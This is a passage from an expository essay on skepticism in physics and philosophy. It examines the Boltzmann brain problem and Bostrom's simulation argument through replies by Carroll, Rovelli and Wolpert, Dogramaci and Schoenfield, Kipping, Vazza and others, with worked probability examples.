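| Ordinary observers | 10¹¹ to 10¹²⁴ | 10¹¹ to 10¹²⁴ |
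| Boltzmann brains | practically none | e^(10¹²²) |

A human brain weighs more than a thousand times as much as Carroll's one-gram brain, but this only raises 10⁶⁶ to about 10⁶⁹, which is still tiny compared with 10¹²².

Our universe may not resemble the long-lived one. Carroll, Kim Boddy and Jason Pollack have argued that empty space would settle into a quantum state in which nothing changes, so no brains would form, though other physicists disagree about what happens in such a state. Space as we know it could also decay into a different kind of space before many brains appeared. This decay would kill us too, but Carroll estimates that even if it happened fast enough to solve the problem, the risk to the earth would be about one in 100 million per century. Norton doubts that arguments about gas in a closed box apply to a universe that may be infinite. He adds that the force responsible for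 some radioactive decay does not work the same way backward in time.

These doubts could prove decisive. Still, it would be odd if I could trust my memory only because of some fact about the distant future of empty space. Philosophers who reply to the hypothesis suppose that the physics works and ask what would follow.

### From many brains to me

Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, describe an argument that we can put as follows:

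1. The evidence supports a model of the universe in which nearly all the observers with exactly my experience are Boltzmann brains.
2. I am equally likely to be any of the observers with exactly my experience.
3. So I am almost certainly a Boltzmann brain.

Premise 2 is self-locating indifference. Adam Elga proposed a version of it in 2004, and it seems reasonable in simple cases. Suppose I wake up in a windowless room and know that there are 99 rooms like it in Paris and one in Rome, each containing someone with exactly my experience. The natural conclusion is that there is a 99% chance I am in Paris.

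In a dialogue by Carroll, one scientist makes the obvious objection that we can see our arms and legs, so we are not brains floating in space. Another answers that a large enough universe will also contain people who formed by chance, along with their offices and telescopes. The first scientist then looks at the radiation left over from the Big Bang, waits a second, and looks again. The radiation is still there, which would be extremely unlikely if it were a fluctuation. The other scientist replies that most people who remember waiting a second and looking again are fluctuations too. As with the five-minute world, any evidence against the scenario can be explained as part of it.

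Premise 2 covers only observers with my experience, and this restriction is important. James Hartle and Mark Srednicki showed what can go wrong with a broader rule on which I am equally likely to be any intelligent observer. Suppose we learn that there is a 50% chance that a trillion intelligent creatures live in the atmosphere of Jupiter. If they exist, very few of the observers in the solar system are human. By the broader rule, the fact that I am human would reduce the probability that they exist to less than 1%, even though nobody has looked for them. Self-locating indifference doesn't have this consequence, because creatures on Jupiter would not have my experience.

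Norton doubts that fluctuations would produce brains like ours. A person might remember the sun rising on each of the last 365 days. A brain formed at random might remember a sunrise on some days and not on others, and only one of the 2³⁶⁵ possible patterns includes them all. So most Boltzmann brains would be what Norton calls "batty brains," with chaotic memories. He admits that a brain might have chaotic memories and merely believe they were orderly, but that belief would also be only one of many it could have.

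This alone doesn't defeat the argument, because a universe with e^(10¹²²) Boltzmann brains could contain vast numbers with my exact memories even if only a tiny fraction had them. But any given Boltzmann brain would still be very unlikely to have my experience, which matters if self-locating indifference is wrong.

### Carroll's low prior

If I am a Boltzmann brain, my memories of physics lessons and telescopes formed by chance, so I have no reason to believe the theory that led me to think I am one. Carroll calls such theories cognitively unstable, a term he takes from the philosopher David Albert, because accepting them removes the reasons given for believing them.

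Carroll doesn't claim that this proves the theories false. He says that we might really be fluctuations, and that we can't collect evidence against this because the evidence could be a fluctuation too. He proposes giving any theory dominated by Boltzmann brains a prior of zero, or very close to it, because he thinks it unreasonable to give much credence to the idea that we have no right to give much credence to anything.

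This rules out whole models of the universe, not just the hypothesis that we are Boltzmann brains in one of them. Hartle and Srednicki had suggested a less drastic approach, which pairs a theory of the universe with a separate assumption about which of its observers we might be. We could then accept a universe full of Boltzmann brains and assume that we are not among them. Carroll thinks this "seems like cheating," because it uses a difference that the observers can't detect to favor the answer we like.

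But Carroll's own proposal also favors an answer we like. Suppose two theories fit every observation equally well, but only one predicts that the universe will last long enough to fill with Boltzmann brains. Carroll would have us reject that theory in advance. How long the universe lasts doesn't depend on whether we find the answer awkward, so his pragmatic reason for rejecting the theory is not obviously a reason to think it false. Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, also finds it a bit disturbing to need a special principle here. He argues that ordinary Bayesian reasoning can rule out these theories by considering how probable each one makes our observations.

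### Laws and the records behind them

Rovelli and Wolpert find the fault in the argument rather than in the theories. They write D for all the data I have now, including my memories and every written record, L for the laws of physics, and B for the hypothesis that I am a Boltzmann brain. They grant that D and L together make B very probable. If all I know is the present state of the world and the laws, entropy was probably higher in the past, as in the example of the ten molecules.

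But how do I know the laws? A law relates what happens at one time to what happens at another, so I can't discover it from a snapshot of the present. I need to know how past experiments went, and I have only present records of them. I therefore need another assumption, R, which is that these records are reliable.

If I accept R, then D and R make L very probable. Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, express the probability of B as:

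P(B | D, R) ≈ P(B | D, R, L) × P(L | D, R)

The last term is close to 1. The term before it is close to 0 because a Boltzmann brain's records are not reliable, so B contradicts R. Their product is thus close to 0. If the two terms were 0.001 and 0.99, for example, the product would be 0.00099. The formula is approximate because it ignores the possibility that L is false, but in this example that possibility could add at most 0.01, so the probability that I am a Boltzmann brain would be less than 1.1%.

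If I don't accept R, I have no reason to believe L, and without L, D does not support B. Either way, I have no good argument that I am a Boltzmann brain.

Rovelli and Wolpert compare the mistake to convicting someone on part of the evidence. A security video shows that Bob was in John's house when John was shot. Bob was jealous of John, and his fingerprints are on the gun. But a second video shows a robber taking the gun from Bob's coat and shooting John. Bob looks guilty only if we leave out the second video. Similarly, I look like a Boltzmann brain only if I keep the laws of physics but leave out the reliability of the records I learned them from.

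Someone might object that the laws could be true even if I have no reason to believe them. Rovelli and Wolpert answer that a probability always depends on what we know or assume, so I can't use the laws to work out how likely I am to be a Boltzmann brain unless I have some reason to rely on them.

The philosopher Wayne Myrvold had already made a similar point, which Norton thinks should be "the first and, quite possibly, the last response." The point does show that nobody can comfortably use physics to argue that they are a Boltzmann brain. But R is a strong assumption. It comes close to denying B, so naturally B is improbable once we assume R. The argument gives someone who already doubts their memory no reason to trust it. Rovelli and Wolpert, who think a person is as likely to be a Boltzmann brain as a butterfly's dream, accept this. They call the reliability of records a guess, and defend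 it because it leads to a coherent picture of the world that makes good predictions.

### Whether instability is enough

The argument can also be used against R. If I assume that my records are reliable, and physics then implies that they probably aren't, perhaps I should give up the assumption. Elga's *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* describes how hard it is to settle on a view. If I become confident that I am a Boltzmann brain, I should think that my evidence about the universe was randomly generated. But if I go back to trusting that evidence, the same argument applies again.

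Some philosophers therefore doubt that instability justifies rejecting theories that predict Boltzmann brains, as Carroll wants. Matthew Kotzen argued in 2021 that instability is not enough to rule out the hypothesis that I am a Boltzmann brain. Avni, in *The Boltzmann Brains Puzzle*, goes further, arguing that even if I suppose I am one, I should be confident in the theories that predict them. If so, concluding that I am a Boltzmann brain doesn't undermine the theories that support that conclusion. Avni thinks that it may be rational to believe I am probably a Boltzmann brain, and that cosmologists should carry on as before.

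In 2023 David Wallace reached Carroll's conclusion without relying on instability. As Dogramaci and Schoenfield explain, he distinguishes the reports scientists read in journals from the experimental results those reports describe. Let T be a theory that predicts too many Boltzmann brains. Wallace assumes that, given the reports we have, they are very probably reliable. He also assumes that if T is true, they are very probably not reliable.

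It follows that T is improbable. Suppose that the reports have a 99% chance of being reliable overall, but only a 1% chance if T is true. The probability that T is true *and* the reports are unreliable is then 0.99 times the probability of T. This can't be more than 0.01, the total probability that the reports are unreliable, so the probability of T is at most:

0.01 / 0.99 ≈ 1%

This is neater than setting a prior to zero because we dislike a theory's implications. But it works only for someone who remains confident in the reports after reading them, and a skeptic who thinks physics has undermined that confidence will not accept that condition. Dogramaci and Schoenfield add that the proof depends on a gap between reports and results. If I could look up and see a universe full of Boltzmann brains, it is unclear what would count as the report.

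### Evidence about the universe and evidence about me

Dogramaci and Schoenfield do not object to the idea that the universe is full of Boltzmann brains. They deny that this would make me likely to be one instead of an ordinary observer, whose perceptions and memories are mostly reliable. They argue for this using the odds form of Bayes' theorem.

Suppose the prior odds that I am a Boltzmann brain are 1:100, which Dogramaci and Schoenfield think is much too generous to the skeptic. The odds would become even only if my evidence were 100 times as likely for a Boltzmann brain as for an ordinary observer. They argue that it is less likely. An ordinary observer's experience has to fit a real environment, but a Boltzmann brain could experience anything, including an "unimaginably nightmarish jumble of incoherent sensations." If an ordinary observer could have any of a trillion experiences and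 a Boltzmann brain any of a quadrillion, all equally likely for each, then having an experience that both could have would lower the odds from 1:100 to 1:100,000.

They reach the same result if my evidence is about the things around me, such as the fact that there is an apple here, because most Boltzmann brains have nothing around them.

As with the narrow vat hypothesis, my experience favors the specific hypothesis that I am a Boltzmann brain having exactly this experience, but not the general hypothesis that I am a Boltzmann brain.

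Evidence can support one claim, and that claim can support a second, without the evidence supporting the second. Dogramaci and Schoenfield show this with a roulette wheel. Learning that the ball landed on 1 or 2 makes it more likely that it landed on 2 or 3, and learning that it landed on 2 or 3 makes it more likely that it landed on 3 or 4. But a ball that landed on 1 or 2 cannot have landed on 3 or 4. So even if my evidence supports a universe full of Boltzmann brains, and such a universe makes it more likely that I am one, my evidence may not make it more likely that I am one.

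However, they openly adopt a prior that already favors ordinary observers. They assume that philosophers have dealt with the evil demon and the brain in a vat, and ask only whether cosmology adds new grounds for skepticism. Their argument can't help anyone who was worried about being deceived before hearing of Boltzmann brains.

The prior also must not depend on the number of Boltzmann brains. Suppose the universe contains a billion ordinary observers, one of whom has my experience, and 10¹⁰⁰⁰ Boltzmann brains, one in 10¹⁰⁰ of which has it. If I was equally likely to be any observer to begin with, the prior odds were 10⁹⁹¹ to 1 that I was a Boltzmann brain. My coherent experience is 10⁹¹ times less likely for a Boltzmann brain than for an ordinary observer, which reduces the odds to 10⁹⁰⁰ to 1. I would still almost certainly be a Boltzmann brain, so Dogramaci and Schoenfield need a reason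 to reject self-locating indifference.

Dogramaci and Schoenfield argue that self-locating indifference would stop us from learning about the universe. In their example, either 99% or 1% of the brains with my experience are Boltzmann brains. If I am one myself, my experience came about by chance and gives me no information about how many others there are. They therefore assume that, if I am a Boltzmann brain, the 99% hypothesis is less than 50% probable. But by self-locating indifference, I am 99 times as likely to be a Boltzmann brain if that hypothesis is true, so supposing that I am one multiplies the hypothesis's odds by 99. Its probability can stay below 50% only if it was below 1% before I supposed this, whatever evidence I have.

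If I then learn for certain that I am an ordinary observer, the probability falls to about one in 10,000. I could know that my eyes work well and see Boltzmann brains wherever I looked, yet still have to conclude that most brains like mine are ordinary. Dogramaci and Schoenfield call a result like this absurd.

A defender of self-locating indifference can explain the fall from 1% to one in 10,000. If 99% of the brains with my experience are Boltzmann brains, I am unlikely to be an ordinary observer, so learning that I am one is evidence against the 99% hypothesis. But this doesn't explain why a clear view of the sky should have been such weak evidence to begin with, and I think the objection is strong.

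Dogramaci and Schoenfield think the mistake is to treat myself as a random sample of the people who share my evidence. They illustrate this with an urn that is equally likely to contain two red marbles and one blue or two blue and one red. Many people have drawn marbles from it and put them back, and I know that at least one drew red and at least one drew blue. If I now draw a red one, the probability that most of the marbles are red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Learning only that *someone* drew red couldn't change the probability, because I already knew that. Similarly, in a large enough universe someone was bound to have my experience, but it didn't have to be me.

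They allow that experience could support a skeptical hypothesis. In an example they take from Kotzen, a ticker tape runs across my field of vision with the message that I am in the Matrix and that people are trying to get me out. That would be good evidence of deception, because it is much more likely if I am being deceived than if I am not.

### Which moment to start from

Wolpert and Rovelli became more cautious in their 2025 paper with Scharnhorst. They treat the entropy of the universe as something that changes at random, tends strongly toward high values, and behaves the same way in both directions of time. To work out the universe's history, we also have to specify its entropy at one or more moments. The mathematics then gives the probable values at other times.

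| Hypothesis | When we take entropy to have been low | Expected entropy at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann brain | Now | Higher before and after now |
| "1000 CE" | The year 1000 | Higher before and after the year 1000 |
| Past hypothesis | The Big Bang | Rising ever since |

The equations are the same in each row, and nothing in physics determines which moment to choose. The usual argument for the second law therefore has the same structure as the argument for Boltzmann brains, since both depend on the entropy at a single moment. Wolpert and colleagues object that we should use all the data we are confident of, including data about entropy both now and shortly after the Big Bang. If we use both, the Boltzmann brain hypothesis fails, because entropy must have risen from its very low early value. But for some values of these two entropies, entropy would probably have fallen slightly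 just before the present, so the second law would not have held without exception.

Using the data about the Big Bang means trusting records again, and records seem to depend on the second law. I can infer from footprints on a beach that someone walked there only because I assume that the sand was smooth beforehand and that the footprints didn't form by chance. Wolpert and colleagues think this circularity can't be avoided without a prior. They even say that before astronomers found evidence of the Big Bang, people should have considered the Boltzmann brain hypothesis just as probable as the second law. That follows only if nothing except data about entropy can favor one over the other. But most of us would say that people in 1850, before that evidence was found, had good reason to trust their memories.

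The paper also examines what instability can prove. Let R again be the claim that our records are reliable. Suppose that if R is true, B is 99% probable, because reliable records teach us the laws and the laws point to Boltzmann brains. Suppose also that if B is true, R is only 1% probable. The probability that both are true is 0.99 × P(R), and it is also 0.01 × P(B), so:

P(R) = P(B) / 99

This means that R can't be much more than 1% probable, but B could have almost any probability. An unstable argument for B therefore doesn't show that B is false. If we add that R is very probable, we get a contradiction and have to give up one of the assumptions, but the mathematics doesn't determine which. Wallace keeps the claim that our records are probably reliable, so he has to deny that reliable records would make B probable. A skeptic can instead give up the claim that our records are probably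 reliable.

Wolpert and colleagues also question whether B would make our records worthless. They define B as the claim that the entropy of the whole universe was higher in the past. But the entropy of part of a system can change in the opposite direction from the whole, as when food cools in a refrigerator while the kitchen warms up. A memory interacts with its surroundings, so it might be reliable even if the entropy of the universe had been falling.

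Their "1000 CE" hypothesis avoids cognitive instability. Suppose that by chance the entropy of the universe fell until the year 1000 and has been rising ever since. Newton and Boltzmann lived, and the experiments that taught us the laws of physics took place, so believing the hypothesis gives me no reason to doubt those laws. But the Roman Empire never existed, and what we take to be its ruins formed by chance. The hypothesis is much like Russell's five-minute world with an earlier starting date.

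However, this hypothesis lacks most of what made Boltzmann brains seem likely. Entropy was lower in the year 1000 than it is now, and fluctuations become enormously rarer as they get larger. If a fluctuation explains my evidence, it is far more likely to have reached its lowest entropy now than a thousand years ago. The variant shows that Carroll's objection doesn't cover every hypothesis of this kind, but it gives no new reason to think that history began in the year 1000.

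Wolpert and colleagues conclude that neither the standard argument for the Boltzmann brain hypothesis nor the standard criticisms of it settle whether it is true. They take no side because they think any verdict depends on a prior that can't be derived from physics.

### What an observer should expect

The replies so far assume that I am either an ordinary observer or a Boltzmann brain and don't know which. McQueen and Müller (2026) disagree about whether this assumption makes sense, and they wrote *Realism about the external world* together to find out exactly where they differ. One side holds that there is an external physical world and that we are part of it. The other, algorithmic idealism, which Müller has developed in earlier work, holds that first-person states are fundamental and that the physical world emerges from them.

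The idealist begins with a question that physics seems unable to answer. Suppose someone scans me while I sleep and runs many slightly different copies of me on a computer. What should I expect to experience when I wake up? Physics can describe one person before the scan and many afterward, but no experiment that others could check would show which of them I had become. If I assign the copies equal probability, I am adding a principle that does not follow from physics, and the same is true if I count Boltzmann brains this way.

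On the idealist's account, I am a pattern of information that may exist in many places at once, so asking whether I am the ordinary brain or the Boltzmann brain is like asking whether the number five is the fingers of my left hand or my right. But I can still ask what I will experience next. The idealist answers with a rule based on Solomonoff's, which favors continuations that a short program could produce. An ordinary afternoon continues the pattern of my life so far, whereas a program would have to specify the random sensations of a disintegrating brain bit by bit. I should therefore expect an ordinary afternoon, however many Boltzmann brains the universe contains. This also means that cosmologists can't reject a theory because it predicts too many of them. Ebtekar and colleagues, who treat the problem as a version of the No Free Lunch theorem, agree about this last point.

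The realist objects that the pattern may include more than I am aware of. When an insect crawls toward the edge of a table, its nervous system may contain information about the edge without the insect being aware of it, and that information makes its fall predictable. The outer layers of a Boltzmann brain might likewise contain traces of the chaos around it, which would make its disintegration predictable and therefore likely. The idealist replies that nearly all Boltzmann brains would contain almost no information about their surroundings, because only chance put the two together.

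The realist also asks what these probabilities are probabilities of. If a self moves from pattern to pattern like a soul, then some patterns may have no self in them, and a friend I am talking to might be one of these. If a self is only a series of connected patterns, something has to connect them, and patterns that are not located in space and time have no obvious connection. The idealist replies that physicists use quantum probabilities successfully without agreeing on what they mean, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Scientists can test quantum probabilities by repeating an experiment, and nobody can do that with a private expectation about waking up as a copy. Both authors agree that the meaning of the probabilities needs more work.

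I don't have to be an idealist to accept that physics alone doesn't require me to count observers. Dogramaci and Schoenfield believe in an ordinary physical world, and they also refuse to count observers. The idealist's rule is another prior, which favors simple continuations, whereas self-locating indifference treats all matching observers alike. The idealist's rule is also about what will happen next, so it could be right about every future moment without establishing whether the past I remember really happened.

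## The simulation argument

Boltzmann brains would outnumber ordinary observers only if the universe lasted long enough for chance to produce them. In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that simulated people might outnumber us much sooner, because a civilization could make them on purpose. These people are like the brain in a vat, except that their brains are part of the program too. Bostrom tried to work out from facts about technology how likely we are to be among them.

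Bostrom estimated that simulating every human mind in history would take at most about 10³⁶ operations. He also estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second, so it could finish in a millionth of a second. He called such a program an "ancestor simulation" and a civilization advanced enough to run one "posthuman." He assumed that a program with the right structure would be conscious, whatever hardware it ran on.

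His conclusion was that at least one of these claims is true:

1. Almost no civilizations at our level survive to become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations run ancestor simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

The argument depends on a simple formula:

fₛᵢₘ = (fₚ × fᵢ × Nᵢ) / (fₚ × fᵢ × Nᵢ + 1)

Here fₛᵢₘ is the fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations. fₚ is the fraction of civilizations at our level that become posthuman, fᵢ is the fraction of posthuman civilizations that choose to run ancestor simulations, and Nᵢ is the average number of simulations those civilizations run. The product fₚfᵢNᵢ is the average number of simulated histories for each real one, and the 1 stands for the real history.

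Suppose that one civilization in a thousand runs simulations, so that fₚ × fᵢ is 0.001, and that those civilizations run a million each on average. There are then 1,000 simulated histories for each real one, and the fraction of simulated people is 1,000 / 1,001, or about 0.999. Other inputs give very different results:

| Civilizations that run simulations | Average number each runs | Fraction of people who are simulated |
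|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 1,000,000 | 0.999 |
| One in a million | 1,000,000 | 0.5 |
| One in a billion | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| One in a thousand | 10 | 0.01 |
| None | – | 0 |

Nobody has measured any of these inputs. We know of only one civilization at our level, and it has neither become posthuman nor died out. The formula also assumes that a simulated history contains as many people as a real one. If each simulation in the first row had only a thousandth as many people, the fraction would be 0.5.

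In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), Bostrom says that his argument begins by assuming that the world is as we believe it to be, whereas the traditional vat argument begins with doubt. He then tries to show that our evidence about technology supports the claim that one of the three alternatives is true. He thinks we have no strong evidence about which one it is, and that most people who find the answer obvious are overconfident. He gives the third alternative a "substantial probability" but usually avoids naming a figure. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* attributes an estimate of about 20% to him in 2005 and about 25% to David Chalmers in 2022.

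### What might keep the number down

Chalmers gives his own version of the argument in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* (Chalmers, 2024), concluding that either there are "sim blockers" or we are probably simulated. A sim blocker is a reason why most beings with experiences like ours would not be simulated. Examples are early extinction, a lack of interest in running simulations, and the possibility that simulated people cannot be conscious.

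The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith takes this last possibility seriously. He suspects that consciousness depends on electrical oscillations in living neurons, which a computer could represent but would not have. Chalmers answers that the parts of a computer really affect one another in the same pattern, and he thinks consciousness depends on that pattern. The copy also doesn't have to be perfect. Brains are noisy, so a neuron could fire a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) late without the person behaving any less like a human.

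Chalmers also argues that Godfrey-Smith should take the hypothesis seriously even if he remains doubtful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that conscious, humanlike simulations are possible, and a 10% chance that civilizations would create a great many of them. If these are independent and there are no other sim blockers, the chance that most humanlike beings are simulated is 1%. However, the 10% figures are no better measured than the inputs to Bostrom's formula. If the chance that any civilization survives long enough is also 10%, the result falls to 0.1%.

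*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* proposes a reason why posthuman civilizations might not create simulated people. A civilization that can't rule out being simulated may be risking its own existence if it creates them, because they may create simulations of their own, and so on, until the outermost computer is overloaded or its owners shut everything down. Any civilization unsure whether it is simulated faces this danger, so nearly all of them may refrain.

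This deterrent would have to be very strong. By Bostrom's formula, if one civilization in a thousand would otherwise run a million simulations, fear would have to stop 999 out of every 1,000 of those civilizations just to reduce the fraction of simulated people to one-half. The deterrent would also weaken as more civilizations refrained, because if hardly anyone is simulated, a civilization has little reason to fear that it is. Preston Greene, who first raised the danger, noticed that this makes it hard for a civilization to settle on a decision.

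### Even odds

In 2016 Elon Musk said the odds are one in billions that we live in "base reality," the one world that is not simulated. In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, Kipping (2020) objects that such figures come from counting simulations as if we already knew somebody runs them.

Kipping compares two hypotheses. On one, nobody ever runs simulations with conscious inhabitants, whether because they can't or because they don't want to. On the other, somebody does. He gives each a prior of 1/2. The only evidence he uses at first is that we exist and are conscious, which he treats as certain on both hypotheses, so the probabilities stay at 1/2. If there are no simulations, we must be in base reality. If there are N simulated worlds, he gives us one chance in N + 1 of being in base reality. So:

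P(base reality) = 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 / (N + 1)

The probability that we are in base reality is 75% with one simulated world and 50.00005% with a million. As the number of simulated worlds grows, the probability that we are simulated approaches 50% but never reaches it.

That limit comes from the prior. If we split Kipping's first hypothesis into Bostrom's two alternatives, early extinction and lack of interest, and give each of the three alternatives a prior of 1/3, the probability that we are simulated can't reach one-third. Once again, the principle of indifference gives a different answer when the alternatives are listed differently. Kipping acknowledges that even odds may be too generous to the simulation hypothesis because it is more complex. His calculation is still a good reply to Musk, since it shows that a hypothesis doesn't become probable just because it implies a huge number of simulations.

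Kipping agrees with Bostrom that the odds would change if we began running such simulations ourselves. We would then know that somebody does it, and Kipping concludes that we would very probably be simulated. But the odds also depend on how many simulated worlds can run simulations. Suppose base reality runs 1,000 simulations, and ten of those run 1,000 each. Only one of the eleven worlds running simulations is base reality, so a world that had just started its own would have a 1 in 11 chance of being base reality. If none of the first 1,000 could run any, a world that succeeded would have to be base reality. Bostrom expects most simulated civilizations never to run simulations, because their simulators would intervene to save computing power.

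### Whether the conclusion undermines the evidence

Our knowledge of physics and computers suggests that there may be simulated people in the future, and Bostrom's argument concludes that we are probably among them. Schwarz finds this odd, because we also know that we are not in the future. Bostrom answers that no one, simulated or not, can tell which generation they belong to, and that if everyone guesses that they live before the first simulations, nearly everyone will be wrong.

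Chalmers's version doesn't mention the future, but Schwarz thinks it shares a deeper fault with the argument about Boltzmann brains. We learn how many neurons a brain has and what computers can do by investigating the world around us. If I am simulated, those methods have probably misled me about what the world is like, so the conclusion discredits the evidence for it. Schwarz continues to trust the methods and rejects self-locating indifference. On his view, it could be very improbable that I am simulated even if most people like me are.

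Bostrom replies to the charge that his argument undermines itself. If we are in a simulation, the third alternative is true. If we aren't, our evidence about technology is reliable, and it shows that one of the three alternatives is probably true. Either way, we should accept that one of them is true. This is a good defense of the list, but it doesn't show how likely each alternative is. To argue that we are probably simulated, Bostrom would have to show that extinction and lack of interest are unlikely, which would require evidence about the world outside any simulation.

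Schwarz concedes that his objection is weaker if Chalmers is right that most ordinary beliefs would be true in a simulation. Simulated scientists could then be right about neurons and transistors, and wrong only in believing that nothing exists beyond the world they study. The simulation argument may need only the beliefs they are right about. Schwarz also allows that someone could count a limited form of self-locating indifference among our reliable methods, and so believe on empirical grounds that we are in a simulation, without contradicting themselves. He still finds the hypothesis implausible because it adds an extra layer of reality.

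How many of our beliefs would be true depends on how much of the world the simulators include. Chalmers discusses Eric Schwitzgebel's suggestion that a simulation might contain only one city. A resident who traveled past the edge would vanish and later reappear with false memories of the trip. Chalmers responds that to give the resident detailed memories of a week in San Francisco, the simulators would need a detailed model of San Francisco, and a friend the resident called from there would need someone to talk to. He thinks that in an age of travel and telephones, simulating anything much larger than a brief scene tends to require simulating most of the earth. This is plausible for people and the places they visit, but much less so for the inside of the earth or distant galaxies.

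### Looking for signs

Bostrom points out that we could find evidence of a simulation. A window might appear with a message saying that we live in one and a link for more information. Less directly, if our civilization approached the limits of technology without meeting any serious danger, early extinction would become less likely and the other two alternatives more likely. Evidence can therefore bear on the general hypothesis that we are simulated, although a skeptic can specify a simulation that nobody inside could ever detect.

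In *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) review several proposed signs that we live in a simulation. The best known is a grid structure in space. Physicists who simulate particles often divide space into tiny cubes, and if our simulators did the same, directions along the edges of the cubes would differ slightly from diagonal ones. In 2014 Silas Beane and colleagues suggested looking for this difference in cosmic rays, fast particles that reach the earth from space. Protons with more than about 5 × 10¹⁹ electron volts of energy should lose some of it by colliding with radiation left over from the Big Bang. On a grid, this energy limit would depend on the direction the protons came from.

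Other proposals involve looking for something like rounding errors, such as a constant of nature that drifts for no apparent reason or a brief failure of energy conservation in one place. Another idea is that a quantum particle has no definite state until someone measures it because this saves computation, just as a video game draws only what the player is looking at. But this idea explains behavior physicists already knew about, and it doesn't obviously predict anything new.

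Finding one of these signs would not prove that we live in a simulation, since space might be grainy or constants might drift in a world that nobody programmed. The absence of a sign counts only against simulations that would have produced it. Bostrom doubts that advanced simulators would simulate the whole universe on an evenly spaced grid, because that would waste enormous computing power. Human physicists already use improved methods that remove the effects Beane's test would detect. The simulators could also correct mistakes by editing the memory of anyone who noticed them. If people report glitches, Bostrom thinks hallucination, faulty memory and fraud are better explanations.

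Suppose, for illustration, that the probability that we live in a simulation is 20% and that one simulation in ten would have shown a visible grid by now. Finding no grid rules out those simulations, but it changes the overall odds only from 1:4 to 0.9:4, which lowers the probability to about 18%. As with Huemer's faulty vats, the evidence can rule out badly made deceptions but doesn't count against well-made ones.

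### Whether anyone could run it

Some physicists have argued that no computer could simulate our universe at all. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, starts from the principle that information is physical. Erasing one bit releases at least this much energy as heat:

k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the computer's temperature above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.69. Vazza uses the largest number of bits that physics allows a region to contain and assumes the computer is as cold as empty space is today, about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero.

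| Simulation | Smallest detail | Bits | Minimum energy to encode them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | About 3 × 10³⁰ times the energy of the visible universe |
| The earth in full detail | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | Roughly the mass of a large star cluster, converted to energy |
| The earth in low detail | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ cm | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | What the sun gives off in two minutes |

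The last row depends on neutrinos, particles that pass through the whole planet and rarely interact with anything. Detectors have recorded some with energies of about 10¹⁷ electron volts, which correspond to a length of 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ centimeters. Vazza argues that a simulation would need detail at least this fine throughout the earth's interior to reproduce their behavior. An advanced civilization might find the energy to store the data, but he calculates that even a black hole, the fastest computer physics allows, would take geological ages to simulate one second.

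Bostrom replies that nobody needs to simulate the earth's interior. The program has to show people only what they would notice, so it could generate a detector's readings without simulating a neutrino's path through the planet. His estimate of 10³⁶ operations covered only the simulation of human minds. Edge and Brown (2026) made a similar objection in a published commentary on Vazza's paper. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, an essay about that commentary, compares the simulation to a video game in which a car can hit a wall even though the wall has no molecules.

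Vazza anticipated this. He accepts that his limits don't apply to a simulation of a single person's brain, but he thinks that giving many people a consistent world would soon require a detailed model of the planet, because people do experiments. The essay correctly objects that he asserts this without calculating it, but its own case that a simulation would need little computation is no more complete. It cites an estimate that people take in only about 10 bits per second, which measures how much reaches a person's attention, not the computation needed to keep everyone's observations consistent. Bostrom recognized in 2003 that some microscopic events can't be invented as needed, because we build devices, such as computer chips, that rely on them, and we can check the results.

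Leaving things out of a simulation also makes it harder to answer Schwarz. According to the essay, there would be no atoms when nobody was measuring them, and no moon. If so, many of our beliefs about the physical world would be false, including some of those we use to estimate what computers can do. A more complete simulation would give us better evidence for the argument, but fewer such simulations could be run with the available computing power. Bostrom expects simplified simulations to be far more common than complete ones.

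An argument from undecidability would need no assumptions about energy, but undecidability alone doesn't show that a simulation is impossible. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The laws of physics may also raise questions that no program can answer, but a computer wouldn't have to answer them to simulate a world with those laws. In the Game of Life, for example, simple rules turn squares on a grid on or off. No program can decide for every starting pattern whether it will die out, yet any home computer can run the game step by step. A stronger argument would have to show that our observations contain something no program could produce, even approximately. An outer world might also contain machines more powerful than any Turing described. Vidal and colleagues mention speculative kinds of spacetime that would allow this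 even under physics like ours.

Vazza assumes that the outer world has our physics, but when he let the constants of nature vary at random over 20 powers of ten, he found many combinations that would make the low-detail earth feasible to simulate. He adds that if the outer world had entirely different laws, we could no more work them out than conscious creatures in *Pac-Man* could discover gravity. For the same reason, Kipping concludes that physics can't convincingly rule out a simulation.

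Vazza's assumption is fair to use against Bostrom's argument, but not against the bare hypothesis that we are simulated. Bostrom uses our own physics to estimate what posthuman civilizations could do. If the outer world works differently, Vazza's limits no longer apply, but neither do Bostrom's reasons for thinking that simulations would be easy to run and numerous. Avoiding the energy problem this way leaves the simulation hypothesis possible but without evidence from technology, much like the original vat hypothesis.

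## Why science sets untestable hypotheses aside

Physicists have proposed ways to look for a grid in space, but no one has proposed an instrument for detecting Descartes's demon. According to Rovelli and Wolpert, the world might secretly be different in innumerable ways that no rigorous argument excludes. For example, the entire universe might be one soul's dream. They describe these possibilities as a "grey ocean" of nonsense, which scientists usually ignore until something makes one of them plausible.

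Scientists have reason to ignore most of these hypotheses because there are so many. A scientist who examined one every day for forty years would get through about 14,600, and would have no reason to start with the demon. But a lack of time is not evidence that a hypothesis is false. Rovelli and Wolpert also think such hypotheses are unlikely and that no data could bear on many of them. These are separate objections, because how likely a claim is does not determine whether it can be tested.

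### Whether being improbable is enough

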